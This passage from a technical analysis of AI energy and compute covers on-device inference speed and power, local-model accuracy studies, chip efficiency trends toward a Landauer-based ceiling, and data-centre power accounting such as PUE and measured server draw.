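A laptop has a fan and a larger battery. In the same tests, a laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 GPU generated 132 tokens a second on battery power, with no slowdown from heat. Its GPU drew 34 watts, or 0.30 joules per token for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Twenty runs took less than six minutes and used 12% of the battery. At that rate a charge would last about 45 minutes, well short of the two to three hours that Tummalapalli and colleagues estimate.

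Robots vary too much for a single figure, but the same calculation applies. Suppose a walking robot has a computer with 200 GB per second of memory bandwidth and a 40-watt heat budget, a 1,000 watt-hour battery, and motors that average 300 watts. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits could generate at most 50 tokens a second, and memory reads would take 8 watts. If the whole computer used about three times that, as the phone chips did, it would draw roughly 25 watts and stay within its heat budget. The robot's running time would fall from 3.3 hours with the motors alone to 3.1 hours.

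The battery hardly matters here because the motors use most of its energy. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal because a robot has to act in time. If each decision takes ten tokens, this robot can make at most five decisions a second. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it would need almost two seconds per decision, which might be fast enough to plan a route but not to catch a falling cup.

Small robots have much less power available. A Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, with a Hailo-10H accelerator generated 6.9 tokens a second with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its speed did not drift over twenty runs. Tummalapalli and colleagues report that the whole system drew 1.87 watts, but they also list an idle draw of about 3.5 watts for the same hardware, so the lower figure probably omits some of the power used.

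### What local models can answer

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the work now sent to data centres could run locally. They gave about a million single questions to more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half were real chat requests and most of the rest were reasoning problems. For the chat requests, an AI judge counted an answer as a success if it was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. They checked answers to the other questions against reference answers.

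The headline result is that local models successfully answered 88.7% of the questions. This counts a question as answered if any local model got it right, so it assumes that the right model is always chosen for each question. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3%. The best local model did well on 88.9% of the chats but only 64.9% of the main set of reasoning problems, and about 95% of the hardest of those went unsolved.

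The study's other measure is accuracy divided by power. It rose 5.3-fold in two years:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Hardware | Quadro RTX 6000 | RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Questions answered | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |

The study attributes a 3.1-fold gain in accuracy per watt to better models and a 1.7-fold gain to better hardware. The hardware figure is questionable. Dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt implies that the M4 Max draws 171 watts with GPT-OSS-120B but about 350 watts with the Qwen3 models. Different models may load the chip differently, but this twofold difference is larger than the gain attributed to hardware.

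Accuracy per watt also ignores time, so a slow chip can score well. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits scored seven times as high as an M4 Max, but took 37 seconds per answer instead of 3.5. Its accuracy per joule was only twice as high. Accuracy per joule is the better measure for a battery-powered device, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that it improved 18-fold over 16 months.

The phone test also shows that little of the headline result applies to phones. The iPhone answered 38% of a smaller set of questions while drawing 9.5 watts, more than twice the power the essay test suggests it can sustain. GPT-OSS-120B would not fit in the phone's 8 GB of memory, because 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 60 GB.

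Answering single questions is easier than carrying out multi-step tasks. In *OpenJarvis*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) replaced the cloud model Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in existing personal assistants, and accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. They then had cloud models rewrite the assistants' prompts, tools and settings, and in some cases retrain the local model, after which everything ran locally. The best local set-ups matched or beat the cloud on four of eight benchmarks and came within 3.2 points on average. Much of the gap therefore came from software designed around another model.

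Local models can perform worse on specialised work. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a local model succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts to build circuit simulations, while a cloud model succeeded in all 12. The local model often reached its token limit, even though that limit was more than twice what the cloud model needed.

### What loosens the bound

Sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters but activates about 13 billion, so at 4 bits per parameter the device reads 6.5 GB per token instead of 23.5 GB. On an M4 Max, which has a memory bandwidth of 546 GB per second, that raises the bound from 23 to 84 tokens per second. The device still has to store all 47 billion parameters, so sparsity helps a laptop with plenty of memory more than a phone.

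Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces both the memory a model needs and the data it reads per token. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points for each halving. A larger model with fewer bits is often the better choice. On a test of graduate-level questions, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 49.0%, against 48.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, and it reads slightly less data per token. But phones already use 4 bits, so the number of bits can be halved at most twice more before it reaches one per parameter.

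A model can also produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large one checks them together. Diffusion language models work on many positions in parallel, and *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026) reports lower power and lower energy per request when a phone's NPU had enough parallel work from such a model. These methods break the bound's assumption of one full read per token, so a forecaster using the bound should check whether the device uses them.

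Better small models don't change the bound, but they improve the answers a device can give within it. Qwen3-4B answered 49.3% of the questions in *Intelligence per Watt*, about the same as the best local model of the year before, which had twice as many parameters. By that comparison, a phone needed half the memory reads for the same quality a year later. Hardware has improved more slowly. On the phones that Cai and colleagues tested, the 7-billion-parameter model ran on the CPU at 8.7 tokens a second with a 2023 chip, 13.2 with a 2024 chip, and between 12.6 and 14.3 with the 2025 chip.

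Finally, the device can send hard requests to a data centre, which may also save battery power. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone that polished text locally drew more than 138% of the power it needed when the cloud did the work. In a simulated day of 80 million questions, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a system that picked the right model 80% of the time would use 64% less energy than one that sent everything to Qwen3-235B. They attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, not to local hardware. A data centre could also run those small models, and more efficiently, because it serves many users at once.

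### Checking a forecast of local AI

A forecaster can also start from a predicted speed and use the bound to work out what hardware it would require. Suppose someone predicts a phone that runs a model with 100 billion active parameters at 30 tokens a second. At 4 bits per parameter, the phone would have to store at least 50 GB of parameters and read 1,500 GB per second, about 26 times what the Xiaomi 15 delivers. At 5 picojoules per bit, the reads would take 60 watts. No plausible phone can shed that much heat, so the forecaster should say whether the prediction assumes a sparse model, several tokens generated per read, or memory access that uses much less energy.

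A prediction that phones will answer as well as today's data-centre models is much harder to rule out. Whether they will depends mainly on how much ability developers can fit into a few gigabytes, which has been increasing quickly. A shortage of data-centre power would not stop this, since people already own the devices.

Running AI on phones takes little electricity. If a billion people each used a tenth of a 15-watt-hour phone battery on AI every day, the phones would generate about 12 trillion tokens a day at an average draw of 63 megawatts, a sixteenth of the example campus's.

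## Projecting efficiency gains and their physical ceiling

In the campus calculation, total computation is proportional to e, the efficiency of the accelerators. A forecast for 2030 or 2040 therefore needs a value of e for chips that nobody has designed yet. Most forecasters extend the past trend, which is reasonable for a few years. But physics limits the efficiency of conventional chips, and at recent rates of improvement they would reach that limit some time between the early 2030s and 2050.

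### How fast efficiency has improved

Koomey's law describes how the number of computations per joule has grown since the first electronic computers. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years since. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey gives almost the same figures, 1.6 and 2.6 years. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he places around 2000.

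Those figures describe computers at peak output. Koomey (2015, *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"*) also reports a faster trend for typical use, with efficiency expected to double about every 1.5 years between 2008 and 2020. Typical use includes the hours a computer spends idle or asleep, when better standby modes save a lot of energy. Accelerators in a data centre work near full power most of the time, so forecasters should use the slower trend for peak output.

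Estimates for AI chips range from 26% to 40% a year:

| Chips | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1946–2000 | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Computers after 2000 | 2.7 years | 29% |
| GPUs in general | 2.7 years | 29% |
| GPUs used for machine learning | 3.0 years | 26% |
| Leading GPUs and TPUs | 2 years | about 40% |

The two middle rows for GPUs come from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, and the last row comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Much of the gap comes from which chips are included. Epoch AI's work on the power demands of training reports annual efficiency gains of 40% for leading AI GPUs and 26% for a broader set. A company that builds a gigawatt campus buys leading chips, so its gains will be closer to the higher figure.

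The choice of numerical precision and time period also matters. Ho and colleagues' 2.7-year figure for GPUs comes from 32-bit arithmetic over about 15 years. The records for leading chips are in 16-bit arithmetic on circuits built for matrix multiplication, which older GPUs lacked. A series that spans the introduction of those circuits includes a jump that designers cannot repeat, because matrix instructions have already removed most of the overhead they were meant to address.

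The 40% figure is also in some doubt. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives it alongside a doubling time of 2.7 years, but efficiency that grows 40% a year doubles in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to growth of 29% a year. The same overview puts the computation per watt of Nvidia's B200 (2024) at about three times that of the A100 (2020), a gain of 32% a year. A cautious forecaster could use 28% as the slow case and 40% as the fast one.

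For 2030, the choice of growth rate makes less difference than one might expect. *Slowdown After 2028* puts a Blackwell chip at about 2.5e15 dense 16-bit operations per second. At 1,000 watts, the low end of Blackwell's rated power, its efficiency is 2.5e12 FLOP/J, which would raise the campus's 100-day total from 1.9e27 FLOP to 3.5e27. Six more years of progress from 2024 would bring the total to 1.5e28 if efficiency improves by 28% a year, or 2.6e28 at 40%.

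### Better circuits and fewer bits

A developer who switched the campus from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers (FP4) would gain more than that. Each halving of precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the switch would roughly quadruple it. The Blackwell campus would reach 1.4e28 FLOP straight away, if the model could tolerate 4-bit precision throughout training.

Chipmakers cannot keep improving efficiency for long by shortening number formats. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

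Extending a past efficiency trend can mislead forecasters if it mixes gains from better circuits with gains from shorter number formats. Suppose circuits improve by 28% a year while formats shrink from 32 to 4 bits over a decade. The shorter formats contribute a factor of eight, or 23% a year, so efficiency at whatever precision developers use appears to grow by 58% a year. Once the formats stop shrinking, growth falls to 28% a year, even though circuits improve as fast as before.

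Data on speed suggest how much the mixture matters. In the introduction to its hardware database, Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grow around 20% a year, with further improvements from matrix circuits and shorter formats. It also finds growth of 36% a year at a constant 16 bits. Both rates measure speed per chip, so part of the growth comes from chips that draw more power. Dally attributes about four of the ten doublings in Nvidia's thousandfold inference speedup to shorter formats.

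The safest method is to extend the efficiency trend at a fixed numerical precision, then add any change of number format as a separate, one-time step.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E ≥ k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the device goes from two possible states to one, which lowers its entropy by k × ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the device must release enough heat to raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much.

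Ordinary logic circuits constantly lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Losing the information about which pair it was necessarily produces heat.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9e-21 joules per bit. Ho and colleagues give 4e-21, which is k × T without the factor of ln 2, but they then add such a large margin that the difference does not affect their result. A colder chip has a lower minimum, but pumping its heat back up to room temperature takes at least enough work to cancel the saving.

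An H100 uses about 7e-13 joules per 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. This ratio overstates the room for improvement because one operation requires many transistors to switch, each switch needs extra energy to avoid errors, and sending signals along wires also uses energy.

### Building up the ceiling

Ho and colleagues start from Landauer's limit and add these costs, using 4-bit operations because they need the least energy. They express the energy of one operation as:

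E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

- Q is the energy per transistor switch.
- N is the number of switches per operation. It also serves as the number of wires to charge, since each switch drives at least one wire.
- c is the capacitance of a wire per metre.
- L is the average length of those wires.
- V is the supply voltage.

The product Q × N covers the transistors and the rest covers the wires. Dividing 1 by E gives the ceiling in FLOP/J. For each input, Ho and colleagues choose a range for the best chip that anyone could build with conventional technology:

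| Input | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 3e-20 J | 1e-18 J |
| N | 30 | 3,000 |
| c | 2e-11 F/m | 2e-10 F/m |
| L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

If a switch used only Landauer's minimum energy, random thermal motion would constantly flip it. Reliable storage probably takes ten to a hundred times as much, and earlier studies put the minimum energy per switch between 3e-20 and 6e-19 joules. Gates on present chips use 1e-16 to 1e-13 joules, so even the highest estimate of the minimum is less than a hundredth of what the most efficient of these gates use.

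To estimate N, Ho and colleagues count the transistors in a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. It has 16 AND gates with 6 transistors each, 8 full adders with 28 each, and 4 half adders with 12 each, for a total of 368. They round this down to 300 to allow for further optimisation. If only a tenth of these switch during an operation, N is 30. For the pessimistic estimate, they assume that all 300 switch and that control circuits multiply the number by ten.

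They derive the factor of ten from the H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Dividing that by the number of 16-bit operations the chip does per clock cycle gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is roughly 50,000 per operation, about ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need.

The capacitance of wires has stayed near 2e-10 farads per metre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 roadmap expects no reduction for 15 years. Thinner wires could have lower capacitance, but their higher resistance would slow the signals. Better insulating material could lower capacitance by a factor of four at most. Designers could space the wires further apart, but signals would take longer to cross the larger chip, and even light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle of the H100's clock. The optimistic end of the estimate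 assumes that engineers somehow reduce capacitance by a factor of ten.

Wire length depends on how small transistors can get. Ho and colleagues infer from the H100's power and clock speed that it has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the distance between neighbouring gates in the most advanced manufacturing process at the time. They apply the same factor of five to future gate distances, which range from 2.5 nanometres, close to the scale of atoms, to the 38 nanometres that the industry roadmap projects for 2037.

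Voltage has a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts in today's chips. At such a low voltage, a transistor passes only about four times as much current when it is on as when it is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saves. In tests on real circuits, total energy was lowest at around 0.2 volts, while some engineers argue for at least 0.5 volts. The range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts includes both values. Ho and colleagues leave out leakage, after calculating that it would be small in a well-designed chip.

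The geometric midpoint of each range gives a rough estimate. The transistors use 1.7e-19 × 300, or 5.2e-17 joules per operation, and the wires use about 5.5e-17. The total is 1.1e-16 joules per operation, or 9.3e15 operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues go further by sampling each input many times from its range, uniformly on a log scale, and allowing for correlations between capacitance, length and voltage. Their average is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule, about half the simple estimate, because the larger of the two energy terms dominates the sum in most draws. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

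To compare this with the H100, they divide by 16, assuming that energy rises with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9e14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4e12. They interpret this as a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving before it reaches that level.

The published range for the wires, 1.5e13 to 1.3e18 FLOP/J, comes from multiplying by V once, but the formula uses V², which gives 2.4e13 to 1.3e19 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues use a best case of about 1e19 elsewhere, so the printed range may be a slip that did not affect the simulation. If the error did affect the simulation, a rough recalculation suggests that correcting it would change the final ceiling by about a factor of two, well within the stated spread.

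### When the trend would reach the ceiling

The number of years is the logarithm of the remaining gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes ln 207 / ln 1.4, or 16 years. The dates in the table are counted from the H100's release in 2022.

| Ceiling, relative to the H100 | At 40% a year | At 28% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 41 times (one standard deviation lower) | 11 years (2033) | 15 years (2037) |
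| 207 times | 16 years (2038) | 22 years (2044) |
| 1,040 times (one standard deviation higher) | 21 years (2043) | 28 years (2050) |

The highest ceiling in the table is 25 times the lowest, but efficiency gains of 40% a year would close that gap in just under ten years. Even a rough estimate of the ceiling therefore gives a useful range of dates. These dates assume that efficiency keeps growing at 40% a year until it reaches the ceiling. Growth would more likely slow as each remaining gain became harder to find, so it could fall below 40% some years before chips reached the ceiling.

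The ceiling hardly matters for a forecast of 2030. Even if efficiency improved by 40% a year, leading chips in 2030 would be about 15 times as efficient as the H100, well below the lowest ceiling in the table.

### Recalculating with a 2026 chip

Current chips do 4-bit arithmetic, so a forecaster can compare them directly with the 4-bit ceiling of 4.7e15 FLOP/J. If each halving of precision doubles the speed, Blackwell's 2.5e12 FLOP/J at 16 bits becomes about 1e13 at 4 bits, a factor of 470 below that ceiling. At 16 bits, it is only a factor of 118 below the 16-bit ceiling.

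The two answers differ because Ho and colleagues assume that going from 16 to 4 bits improves efficiency by a factor of 16, while real chips gain a factor of about four. The assumption fits the multipliers alone, but data movement and control circuitry save less. If designers can cut those overheads too, 4-bit chips have another factor of four to gain; otherwise, the 4-bit ceiling is too high.

Nvidia's newer Rubin chip gives a similar result. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists it at about 5e16 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, and 1,800 to 2,300 watts. If sparsity doubles its speed, as it does the H100's, the dense figure is 1.1e13 to 1.4e13 FLOP/J, which is 340 to 430 times below the ceiling. Starting from 2026, chips would make a 400-fold gain and reach the ceiling in 2044 if efficiency grows 40% a year, or in 2050 if it grows 28% a year.

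On these numbers, Rubin is at most 40% more efficient than a Blackwell chip from two years earlier, well short of the trend. Sharma argues that Rubin's advantage is its faster memory and better links between chips, which make it more efficient at real work than its peak figures suggest. One pair of chips is too little evidence of a slowdown, particularly when both dense figures are estimates.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

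Ho and colleagues call their work a first attempt and aim only for accuracy within an order of magnitude. N is the most important input because it multiplies the energy used by both transistors and wires. Its range spans a factor of 100, and the pessimistic end depends on a guess about how much of the H100 serves 16-bit arithmetic.

The optimistic values also go far beyond what the industry plans. With the roadmap's figures for wires and voltage, and 300 switches per operation, the ceiling falls to 2.4e14 4-bit operations per joule, only 24 times Blackwell's efficiency. If efficiency grows 40% a year, chips would reach that ceiling in about nine years. The roadmap reflects manufacturers' expectations rather than physical limits, but a gain of several hundred times would require advances that the industry was not planning in 2022.

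Memory is a more serious omission. The model treats the wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical, so it leaves out the much longer trip from DRAM. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation would take 0.0002 picojoules, while fetching a 4-bit number from DRAM takes 20 picojoules at today's energy per bit. A chip would have to use each number about 94,000 times before the arithmetic used as much energy as the fetch. The H100 at full speed does about 580 operations per number fetched. Unless memory also improves enormously, real systems will stop well short of the ceiling.

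An estimate of the efficiency limit depends on the technology it assumes. A 2005 paper that Ho and colleagues cite put the limit for the technology of its day at around 1e10 64-bit operations per joule. The supercomputer El Capitan now sustains 5.9e10, according to Sharma. Manufacturing has changed a great deal since 2005, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but anyone who had treated it as a permanent limit would have been wrong by a factor of six within two decades.

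### Other kinds of computer

The ceiling applies to digital chips that represent data as electric charge, dissipate the energy used in each switching operation, and keep memory separate from logic. Ho and colleagues exclude other designs and do not estimate how much energy they could save.

Reversible computing could in principle go below Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and it recovers the charge from its capacitors instead of draining it. It has to charge them gradually, and taking twice as long roughly halves the energy lost. Because each chip would run more slowly, a developer would need more of them, as with lowering the voltage. Designers would also have to rework the circuits so that signals arrive together, which Ho and colleagues consider very challenging with ordinary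 digital transistors.

Optical links send data as pulses of light instead of by charging wires. In the middle case above, wires account for about half of the energy, so eliminating their energy use would only double the ceiling. The gain would be larger if transistors turned out to use little energy and wires a lot, and for longer connections such as those between chips.

An analogue computer represents numbers as voltages or currents and multiplies them using the physics of the device. This avoids most of the switches in a digital multiplier, but noise limits the precision, and converting to and from digital form takes energy. In-memory computing does the arithmetic where the parameters are stored, often with analogue devices. Its main benefit is to avoid the energy used to fetch data from memory, which the model already leaves out. So it might do more to help chips approach the ceiling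 than to help them pass it.

Any of these could change the outlook for the 2040s, but none justifies a higher efficiency estimate for the campus in 2030, because its chips will have to come from factories and designs that are already well advanced.

### What the brain's 20 watts show

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of an H100's power. Physics therefore allows general intelligence at 20 watts, and no energy limit can rule out a human-level machine that uses little electricity, though the brain's example doesn't show whether or when engineers can build one.

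The comparison is much weaker in FLOP/J because nobody has measured how many floating-point operations a brain performs. Sharma cites estimates from 1e15 to 1e17 per second, depending on which events in the nerve cells count as operations. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 5e13 to 5e15 operations per joule. The upper end is close to the 4-bit ceiling for conventional chips, but this is probably a coincidence, given how uncertain both numbers are.

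Sharma concludes that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as AI hardware, which he assumes sustains 1e12 FLOP/J. The advantage would fall to 5 to 500 times if he used Blackwell's peak of 1e13 FLOP/J at 4-bit precision. Comparing by task gives a different answer. A recent phone uses about 6 watts to write fluent text faster than a person can type, though no phone can do most of what a person does.

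A training run of 1e26 FLOP on the example campus takes about 124,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 35,000 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours or so that a brain uses over 20 years of learning. This ratio doesn't measure how wasteful training is, because the developer can copy the trained model as often as it likes, and the brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

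### Dividing long-run growth between energy and efficiency

Over decades, computation can grow only if people use more energy for it or get more computation per joule. Sharma bases his framework on the work of the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the power they can use. To estimate computing capacity, he multiplies total power by the share that goes to computing and by the efficiency of that computing. For 2026 he assumes 1e12 FLOP/J after all losses, close to what the campus formula gives for Blackwell chips in FP8.

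He then projects training compute forward from 3e26 FLOP in 2026 to 2035 at three growth rates, and considers it plausible that the energy for training will grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The table shows the efficiency gain each rate would require if energy grew by a factor of 1,000.

| Scenario | Growth in compute per year | Total growth by 2035 | Efficiency gain needed | Efficiency gain per year |
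|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 3.5 times | 80,000 | 80 times | 63% |
| Better | 4.2 times | 400,000 | 400 times | 95% |
| Optimistic | 10 times | 1 billion | 1 million times | 360% |

Sharma treats the fastest scenario as a stress test because it would take efficiency close to Landauer's limit. He calls the other two feasible with "substantial but not unprecedented" progress, which is too generous. Even the slowest requires efficiency to grow faster than it did before 2000, when Dennard scaling was helping. The middle one requires 4e14 FLOP/J after all losses. With the campus's values for power share and utilisation, a 4-bit chip at the ceiling would deliver about 7.5e14 FLOP/J, so nine years of progress would have to reach more than half of that maximum.

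Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma assumes that efficiency grows only tenfold by 2035 in the slowest scenario. That is 29% a year, in line with past trends, but energy use would have to grow 8,000-fold. At 40% a year, efficiency would improve 21-fold and energy use would still have to grow 3,900-fold. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency would then account for about a quarter of the growth and energy for the rest. A single training run would use 325 terawatt-hours, nearly four-fifths of what the world's data centres used in 2024.

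In the longer run, chip efficiency and energy supply together limit the size of training runs. In their summary of the ceiling model, Ho and colleagues imagine a year-long training run on chips at the efficiency ceiling, using as much energy as the world used in 2021. It would reach about 1e35 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 3e26 FLOP in 2026, it would reach that level in about 14 years. Sharma's fastest scenario would exceed it by 2035.

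Growth at the historical rate therefore has to end by about 2040 unless a different kind of computer replaces conventional chips. It will almost certainly end sooner, since no developer will get all the world's energy for one model. But by Sharma's figures, all data centres together used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024, so their energy use could grow a great deal before the world's total supply limits it.

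## Converting chip power into data-centre power

The campus formula assumes that 40% of a site's power reaches the accelerators. This share, s, comes from equipment specifications, which give the maximum power the hardware can draw. Hardware usually draws less in practice, and a forecaster who mixes maximum and actual figures can misjudge the number of chips on a site by a factor of two.

### From the site boundary to the chip

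*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conventional campus distributes electricity at about 34,500 volts and uses transformers to lower the voltage to 480 at each data hall. Power supplies in the racks convert alternating current into direct current, and regulators beside the chips lower the voltage again to the one volt or less that transistors need. Every step loses some energy as heat. Cooling equipment also uses some of the campus's power, which leaves less for the computers.

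Epoch AI estimated the division of power at a site's peak by multiplying three ratios. Facility power is 1.4 times IT power, IT power is 1.14 times the power of the AI servers, and server power is 1.53 times the power of the GPUs. The product is 2.44, so GPUs take 41% of the total. Each watt that enters the site divides as follows:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Cooling, conversion losses and lighting | 28.6% |
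| Network switches and management computers outside the servers | 8.8% |
| Processors, memory, storage and links inside the servers | 21.7% |
| GPUs | 41.0% |

The ratios of 1.14 and 1.53 come from Nvidia's specifications and reference design for the GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs. The 1.4 is the average of two published figures, 1.44 for data centres above 30 megawatts and 1.35 for sites with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5 in its estimate of 30 gigawatts for all AI chips, but that multiplier comes from the same GB200 racks, so it does not independently confirm the 40%.

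In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that each 700-watt H100 needs 1,700 watts of facility power, a ratio of 2.43. This is close to the newer estimate, but partly by luck, because the differences between their factors nearly cancel. The older estimate uses a factor of 1.96 for all the computing equipment and 1.2 for cooling and losses, while the newer one uses 1.74 and 1.4. Combining the higher values gives a multiplier of 2.7, and combining the lower ones gives 2.1, so s could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.36 to 0.48.

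Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database now assumes a ratio of facility to IT power of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for all other owners. With a ratio of 1.2, s rises to 0.48 and the example campus could do 2.3e27 FLOP in 100 days instead of 1.9e27.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's figures for a site with about 83,000 Blackwell GPUs. The site's five buildings contain 60 main switchboards that can carry about 3 megawatts each, or 180 megawatts in all. Meta calls it a 150-megawatt site, which matches an older allowance of 2.5 megawatts of IT power per switchboard. Each GPU has a thermal design power of 1,200 watts, but Meta planned to limit it to 960. At that limit the GPUs take 44% of the 180 megawatts, close to Epoch AI's share. Multiplying the GPUs'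 combined thermal design power by 2.5 would give 249 megawatts, 38% more than the switchboards can carry.

All these figures describe sites full of GPU servers. Amazon told investors in early 2026 that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also need many ordinary processors. Mytton concludes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that forecasters can no longer estimate AI energy use by counting GPUs alone. For a site that mostly runs agents, s may therefore be lower than 0.4.

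### Power usage effectiveness

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. At a PUE of 1.0, all of a site's power would go to computing equipment. Operators usually calculate PUE from a year's energy use, but a designer needs the peak PUE, the ratio at full capacity. Peak PUE tends to be higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. A forecaster should use peak PUE to work out how many chips a site can power, and average PUE to work out how much energy the site uses.

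| Sites | PUE | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres, 2025 | 1.09 | yearly average | Epoch AI |
| US sites serving AI, 2024 | 1.145 | modelled yearly average | Smith and colleagues |
| Largest cloud companies | 1.2 | assumed peak | Epoch AI |
| Other AI sites | 1.4 | assumed peak | Epoch AI |
| All US data centres, 2024 | 1.45 | modelled yearly average | Smith and colleagues |

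The two US averages come from the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study. The study projects that the AI figure will fall only slightly, to 1.136 in 2030. Even a perfect PUE would save AI sites only about an eighth of their energy.

PUE depends on what the operator counts as IT equipment. Fans inside servers count, although they are only there for cooling. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts for IT, including 10 for server fans, and another 20 for cooling and losses. Its PUE is 1.2. If the operator replaces the fans with pumps that use 3 megawatts outside the servers, total power falls from 120 to 113 megawatts, but PUE rises to 1.26. At its site, Meta planned 2.7 megawatts of IT power and 0.3 of cooling per switchboard, which gives a PUE of 1.11. The IT figure appears to include racks of fans and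 pumps that cool the GPUs, and counting them as cooling instead would raise the PUE to about 1.14.

PUE also does not measure useful work. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier twice on one server with eight H100s. Training took 123 kilowatt-hours with 512 images in each batch, but only 30 with 4,096. A site could run either version at the same PUE, and a hall full of idle servers could also have a good PUE.

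Published capacities don't always include cooling. Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts and says their facility power is 20% to 50% higher, or 18 to 23 gigawatts. Comparing the IT figure with a utility's demand forecast therefore leaves out about 3 to 8 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations.

### Rated power and measured power

Depending on the question, "the power" of an AI site can mean the rated power of its hardware, the power its servers draw during training, the site's average draw, or its rated capacity.

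A server's rated power is usually the sum of the maximum for every component, and the components rarely peak together. The manufacturer of the server that Latif and colleagues tested rated it at 10.2 kilowatts, already less than the 11.3 that Dally gives for an eight-H100 server. They recorded its draw once a minute:

| Activity | Median power | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
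| Training an image classifier, small batches | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model on images and text | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs and processors together | 8.43 kW | 83% |

Even in the stress test, the server never drew more than 8.48 kilowatts. Measurements like these are the basis for the claim, which Newkirk and colleagues repeat, that servers in large training runs draw 70% to 80% of their rated power on average. The tests used a single server, and the language-model test fine-tuned an existing model with part of it frozen, which is quite different from training a frontier model. But a follow-up, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025), added data from a second facility and from runs on several servers, and the highest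 average was 7.79 kilowatts.

The percentage applies to the whole server, which draws 7.92 kilowatts, or 990 watts per GPU. A forecaster who takes 75% of the GPU's own 700 watts and adds nothing for the rest of the server will get 525 watts, just over half the correct figure.

To get from training to a yearly average, Smith and colleagues weight the power of a busy server and an idle one by the time spent in each state:

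average power = operating power × U + idle power × (1 − U)

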